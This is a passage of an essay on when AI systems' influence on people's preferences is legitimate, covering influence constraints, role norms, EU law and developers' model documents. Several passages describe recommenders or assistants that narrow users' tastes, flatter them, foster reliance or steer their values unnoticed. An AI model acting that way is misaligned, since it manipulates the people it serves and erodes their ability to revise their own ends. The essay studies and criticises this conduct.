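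To test for a change in values, researchers could do the same with AI assistants that people use every day for advice. Like Keswani and colleagues, they could give people all the relevant facts about each choice, so that answers depend less on beliefs, and repeat each choice to measure drift. They would also need to ask participants what they believe, because participants may not accept the stated facts. Some of the choices should involve real money. The researchers would also have to follow people who stopped using the assistant, so that they don't mistake departures for changed values.

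## What makes influence on someone's preferences legitimate?

Even if a careful trial found that a music app had given its listeners a lasting taste for concerts, we wouldn't know whether this influence was legitimate. Ann would have called such a change a loss before her music course and a gain afterwards. In their work on DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences an AI system should serve, and found that each either allowed unwelcome influence or made the system too cautious. Another approach is to look at how the change came about, without deciding whether Ann's earlier or later view is right.

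The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of posts, that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. The second requirement matters because a system that froze everyone's values would satisfy the first.

Ammann considers two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something in it and spends weeks listening to it. The other joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste itself cannot be what makes the second case wrong. In Ammann's account, a change is legitimate if the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

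This idea suggests four conditions for legitimate influence: the person knows that someone is influencing her, gets reasons she can assess, can refuse, and can reverse the change later.

### A teacher, an advertiser, a therapist and a recommender

A primary-school teacher's influence fails most of these conditions. A six-year-old doesn't know that school is shaping what she cares about, can't assess the reasons for it and can't refuse to attend. Yet few people think it illegitimate to teach her to share. A better standard for children may be whether the teaching leaves them more able to judge for themselves later. By that standard, it matters whether the Chinese students whose textbooks changed their political views could also read opposing views.

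Adults cannot always assess the reasons in advance either. The man who set out to like jazz had only a hunch that it was worth the trouble. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls a reason "proleptic" when the person acting on it has only a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand better. If the second condition ruled out proleptic reasons, hardly anyone could legitimately acquire a new taste.

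Most people recognise an advertisement and can ignore it, which is harder to do with the teacher's influence. The objection to advertising is that it can sway people without giving them reasons, as when the South African lender's picture of an attractive woman increased the take-up of loans. But friends, songs and good cooking also change what people want without giving them reasons, and hardly anyone thinks that illegitimate. An advertiser who exploits a gambler's addiction seems much worse, because the gambler also finds it hard to refuse.

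A therapy patient usually knows the aim of treatment, agrees to it and can leave. But the illness may impair the abilities that the conditions for legitimate influence rely on. Someone with severe depression, for example, may be unable to give a reason for hope its proper weight. Treatment for a phobia may also work through repeated exposure rather than argument. The legitimacy of therapy therefore depends largely on the patient's consent at the start and on professional rules that stop the therapist from exploiting that consent.

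A recommender can fail all four conditions without coercing anyone. Ammann describes a person who had no particular view of jazz until a recommender showed them many videos about it, and who became obsessed within weeks. She thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She is more confident that the change is illegitimate in a case from *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, where a company has enough power over a population to steer it towards behaviour that is easier to predict and more profitable. The people have no meaningful part in directing the change, and the way their choices are designed makes the change harder to correct. An AI assistant could accidentally do the same. If it kept guessing that its user wanted a burger and fries, it might narrow his tastes until the guess was always right.

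In a comment on that post, one of the researchers behind the simulated-recommender study disputes that such systems will generally make people more predictable. Clickbait, for instance, may get the next click but make the user's later behaviour harder to predict. He also argues that even a completely benevolent firm would face Ammann's problem, because it would still have to specify which changes are legitimate.

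Illegitimate change is hard to identify in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes instructions for raters on spotting "value distortion". Raters may mark a conversation as value distortion only if the user connects regret or discomfort to the AI system's influence, for example by saying that it talked her into a moral position. Regret about an action is not enough. A new position that fits the user's deeper commitments counts as legitimate development.

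This strict rule avoids blaming the AI system for every change of mind, but it misses people who never notice the influence or who have come to approve of it. It can therefore identify some clear cases, but finding few of them would not show that illegitimate change is rare.

Meeting the conditions at every step would not be enough. In Bernheim and colleagues' theory, many small, freely chosen steps can still leave Ann with preferences she would have refused. This is a reason to limit the total change as well as how each step happens.

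### Five constraints on an AI system

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes such limits. It treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, as partly a problem of controlling how those values develop. Its model shares some parts with a DR-MDP but separates beliefs from preferences. It also separates the AI system's action, such as which video to show, from the interaction design, such as whether the next video plays automatically. The system's learned policy determines the action, while designers and institutions determine the interaction design.

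Preferences in the model have four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence.** The total conflict between a person's layers of preference must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a limit.
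- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far from the path they would have followed under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

A meta-preference is normally a person's own preference about how her preferences may change, but in this model the designer imposes these five, and the user need not hold any of them. They may still protect her, though the first two are easy to satisfy in the wrong way.

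Suppose a man wants to read more novels but spends his evenings on short videos. An app could reduce his inner conflict by helping him read or by weakening his wish to be a reader. Kanwal and Tran have the first approach in mind, in which people adjust their practical goals to serve deeper commitments. But the formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so either approach would satisfy it. Reflective endorsement might not reveal the problem either, because the man would be judging the change with preferences the app had already altered.

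The epistemic integrity constraint rules out some of these failures. Bob might approve of having become a conspiracy theorist, but the recommender would have led him into more factual errors. Alice's assistant would also break the constraint if it soothed her with false claims about her diet. A system may still change preferences by correcting errors, as happened in earlier research when Kanwal and Tran corrected students' mistaken ideas about education. But the man who stopped wanting to read may have no false beliefs, so protection against a pure change of taste has to come mostly from bounded influence.

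### How the influence limit works

Kanwal and Tran compare the candidate policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If θ_t is the person's preference state at time t, the gap between the two paths is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under a policy, and d is a measure of distance. A policy passes if the gap never exceeds a cap δ_max and the gaps over the whole period add up to no more than a budget B.

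Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures a woman's taste for short videos over long films. She starts at 20. Her score would rise by 1 point a month under the baseline and by 3 with a certain app. The cap is 10 and the budget is 40.

| Month | Baseline | With the app | Gap | Total of gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 29 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
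| 5 | 25 | 35 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 26 | 38 | 12 | 42 |

The app stays within both limits for five months and exceeds both in the sixth. The constraint also applies to lock-in, which means keeping a person at earlier preferences that she might otherwise have revised. If the app held her at 20 when she would otherwise have moved by 1 point a month, the gaps would total 45 by month 9 and exceed the budget.

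Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences move, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline. Over four months, an app could move a user's preferences the full 10 points in the first month and keep them there. The monthly gaps would total exactly 40, which is within the cap, even though the cap allows no faster change. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap may grow from one month to the next.

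The averages cause a different problem. Suppose a recommender is equally likely to move a political moderate from 50 to 20 or from 50 to 80 on a left-right scale. His average position is still 50, so if he would have stayed at 50 under the baseline, the gap is zero. The recommender would pass while making every such user more extreme. Measuring each outcome's distance from the baseline before averaging would fix this, since both outcomes are 30 points away.

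### Does a slow harmful shift pass?

Whether a slow shift passes depends on how often the company resets the starting point. Suppose an app moves the woman 1.5 points a month further than she would have moved on her own. After six months the gap is 9 and the total is 31.5, so the app passes. If the company resets the starting point to her current taste every six months, the app can pass each time. After two years she is 36 points from where she would have been, though the app has never exceeded a limit.

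If the company instead keeps the original baseline, the app breaks both limits in month 7. But the company then has to estimate what she would have wanted after two years without the app, when she might have changed jobs, had a child or joined a film club. The same limits would also stop an app she chose in order to acquire a taste for long films, because the distance from the baseline is the same whether or not she welcomes the change.

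A randomised trial can help estimate the baseline. Kanwal and Tran mention an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised, followed the news less and reported greater well-being. Such a trial shows how people change on average, but not how a particular user would have developed. Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers drift from session to session, so a tight cap on individual change would flag a good deal of noise.

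Choosing the baseline for measuring a system's influence is partly a moral decision. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational AI system with a human tutor, because tutors are supposed to influence their pupils. The system would then be allowed to shape a child's values about as much as tutors do, which is acceptable only if the tutors' influence is acceptable. They also admit that comparing a system with no intervention works badly when people already have harmful preferences, such as an addiction or a wish to discriminate. If a gambler's craving would have stayed at 90 on a scale without the system, lowering it to 50 would far exceed a 10-point cap on change.

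The researcher who commented on Ammann's post accepts a similar drawback. He suggests judging a system's actions by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing (the inaction baseline). This may block good changes that only the system could cause, but he thinks it at least limits how bad the system's effects can be. That trade-off is sensible for a video app that makes money from viewing time, but poor for a treatment that a patient has asked for.

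Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large the cap or the budget should be. A company that sets its own cap has a reason to set it high. A regulator has less reason to, but would have to choose one number for people who want very different amounts of change. The user could set the cap herself, so that it expressed a real meta-preference, but a system that had already changed her preferences might also have changed the cap she would choose.

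### Norms that come with a role

People already judge influence partly by the role of the person exerting it. A running coach may push a client to want more from herself, while a bank clerk who did the same would be overstepping. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those norms.

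Zhi-Xuan and colleagues arrive at this proposal after considering a simpler one. If people change their preferences only because they learn more, a system can aim for what they would want if they were well informed. This would work for the woman who stopped smoking because of a scan. But it gives no guidance when someone's values themselves change. Ann's taste for concerts, for example, is no better informed than her taste for cards. They also think it is unclear how to add up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves.

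One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that her preferences in one situation apply in another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, but does not manipulate or restrict them. It also considers other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

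Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a language model's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. The model therefore learns a standard for its role from the ratings. On this view, a good assistant would not flatter users even if they gave flattery a thumbs-up.

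The roles of teacher and therapist explain why their influence can be legitimate even though their pupils and patients do not meet all four conditions. Both professions have rules, training and complaints procedures, which partly make up for what a child or a patient cannot judge. Recommender systems have no such settled role. Librarians, newspaper editors and shop assistants all recommend things, but people expect different behaviour from each. If recommender systems were judged by their role, most of the disagreement about them would become disagreement about which of these they resemble.

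A further objection is that outside parties shape norms as well as preferences. Cadets at West Point learn the norms of an officer from the Army, which benefits from those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that many social norms are oppressive and lead people to want things that are bad for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how institutions distort values as they pass them on. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily activity and the market measures as quarterly revenue. Similarly, users who grow up with assistants that flatter them may eventually agree that a good assistant flatters its users.

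Edelman and colleagues hope to deal with this through thick models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. Such a model could help distinguish a change that someone would endorse after deliberation from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. For example, a list of preferences would show the rejection of slavery only as a change in ranking, while a thick model would include the arguments about human dignity. But they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, and deciding which reasons are good would again require a standard.

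Asking more people to help set the norms also carries risks. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) warns that communities differ in how well they can organise such discussions, so the results may favour those that already have more resources. She also cites research on historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose preferred rules for AI differed from the rules developers had written.

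The objection does not defeat the proposal, because norms can come from outside and still be good. For the same reason, Galbraith could not dismiss a taste for literature because schools had taught it. Norms also have an advantage over private tastes because people discuss them openly, so someone who dislikes a norm can argue against it and find allies. This advantage requires that people can discuss the norms outside the systems the norms are supposed to govern.

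### Options, exit and the power to revise one's ends

Ruan proposes a standard for judging economic welfare once AI systems influence the wants they satisfy. She would look at whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their goals, and have a say in how the systems operate. She counts this freedom as part of a good life, not only as a means to it, and holds that large gains elsewhere don't automatically make up for losing it. Her proposal builds on Amartya Sen, who judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

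Ruan's standard can conflict with a limit on how far tastes move. Suppose one listener's taste moves by 30 points, but she can still find her old music, enjoys some of it and could change again. Another listener's taste stays the same because his app hides everything else. A cap of 10 points would flag the first case and might miss the second if he would not have changed anyway. Ruan's standard would favour the first case. It would also flag an AI assistant that faithfully pursued a goal its user had set while making her less and less able to reconsider it.

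The power to revise one's ends is the most important part and the hardest to observe. Someone who never reconsiders her values may be unable to, or may be content with them. Ruan gives no formula or threshold, and says that formal models should come after people have decided what to value. She wants affected people to help set the minimum standards and to be able to challenge them, so her proposal also raises the question of who decides.

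### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only when the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

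The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody planned. The ban can therefore cover an unintended effect, but it usually would not cover a slow change of taste. The woman who comes to prefer short videos understands what she is choosing each evening, suffers no obvious significant harm and may not have encountered any deceptive technique. Like an inaction baseline, the law compares her decision with the one she would otherwise have made, but only after the other conditions are met.

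The preamble also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment with the patient's consent. So the legal treatment of influence already depends partly on the role of whoever exerts it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates recommenders more directly. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors, and they may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone is like.

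These duties help users notice influence and refuse it, but do less to help them reverse it, because switching an algorithm off does not undo all its effects, as the experiment on X showed. A user can also read an accurate list of the factors behind her recommendations without learning how those recommendations will affect her tastes over a year.

The largest services must also assess, at least once a year, whether they create systemic risks, including risks to public debate, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them. This duty can cover slow and unintended effects, since it does not depend on a single manipulative act, but the effects must amount to one of the listed risks. A rise in compulsive use among teenagers would qualify, while a gradual loss of interest in long films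 probably would not.

### What developers ask of their own models

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

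Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves, and warns that Claude's influence could be unusually large because it talks to so many people.

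Both documents go further than the AI Act because they also cover influence that causes no significant harm. They also come closer to the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe for a good assistant. But the companies wrote the documents themselves and can revise them, and a written norm does not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's document already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

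Even a model that follows such rules may slowly change what a person values. Suppose a man asks an assistant for advice every day for a year, and each answer slightly favours caution. No single answer is manipulative, and he might endorse each one on reflection, but by the end of the year he may care less about adventure. Checking one answer at a time would not reveal this change. The developer would have to compare users like him with similar people who had received different advice, and neither document limits how far the two groups' values may diverge.

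The Digital Services Act could make part of this comparison possible for platforms, because it lets approved researchers request data from the largest services to study systemic risks. But records of what people watched would not show what they would have come to want with a different feed. Finding that out would take a randomised trial, which the Act does not require companies to run.
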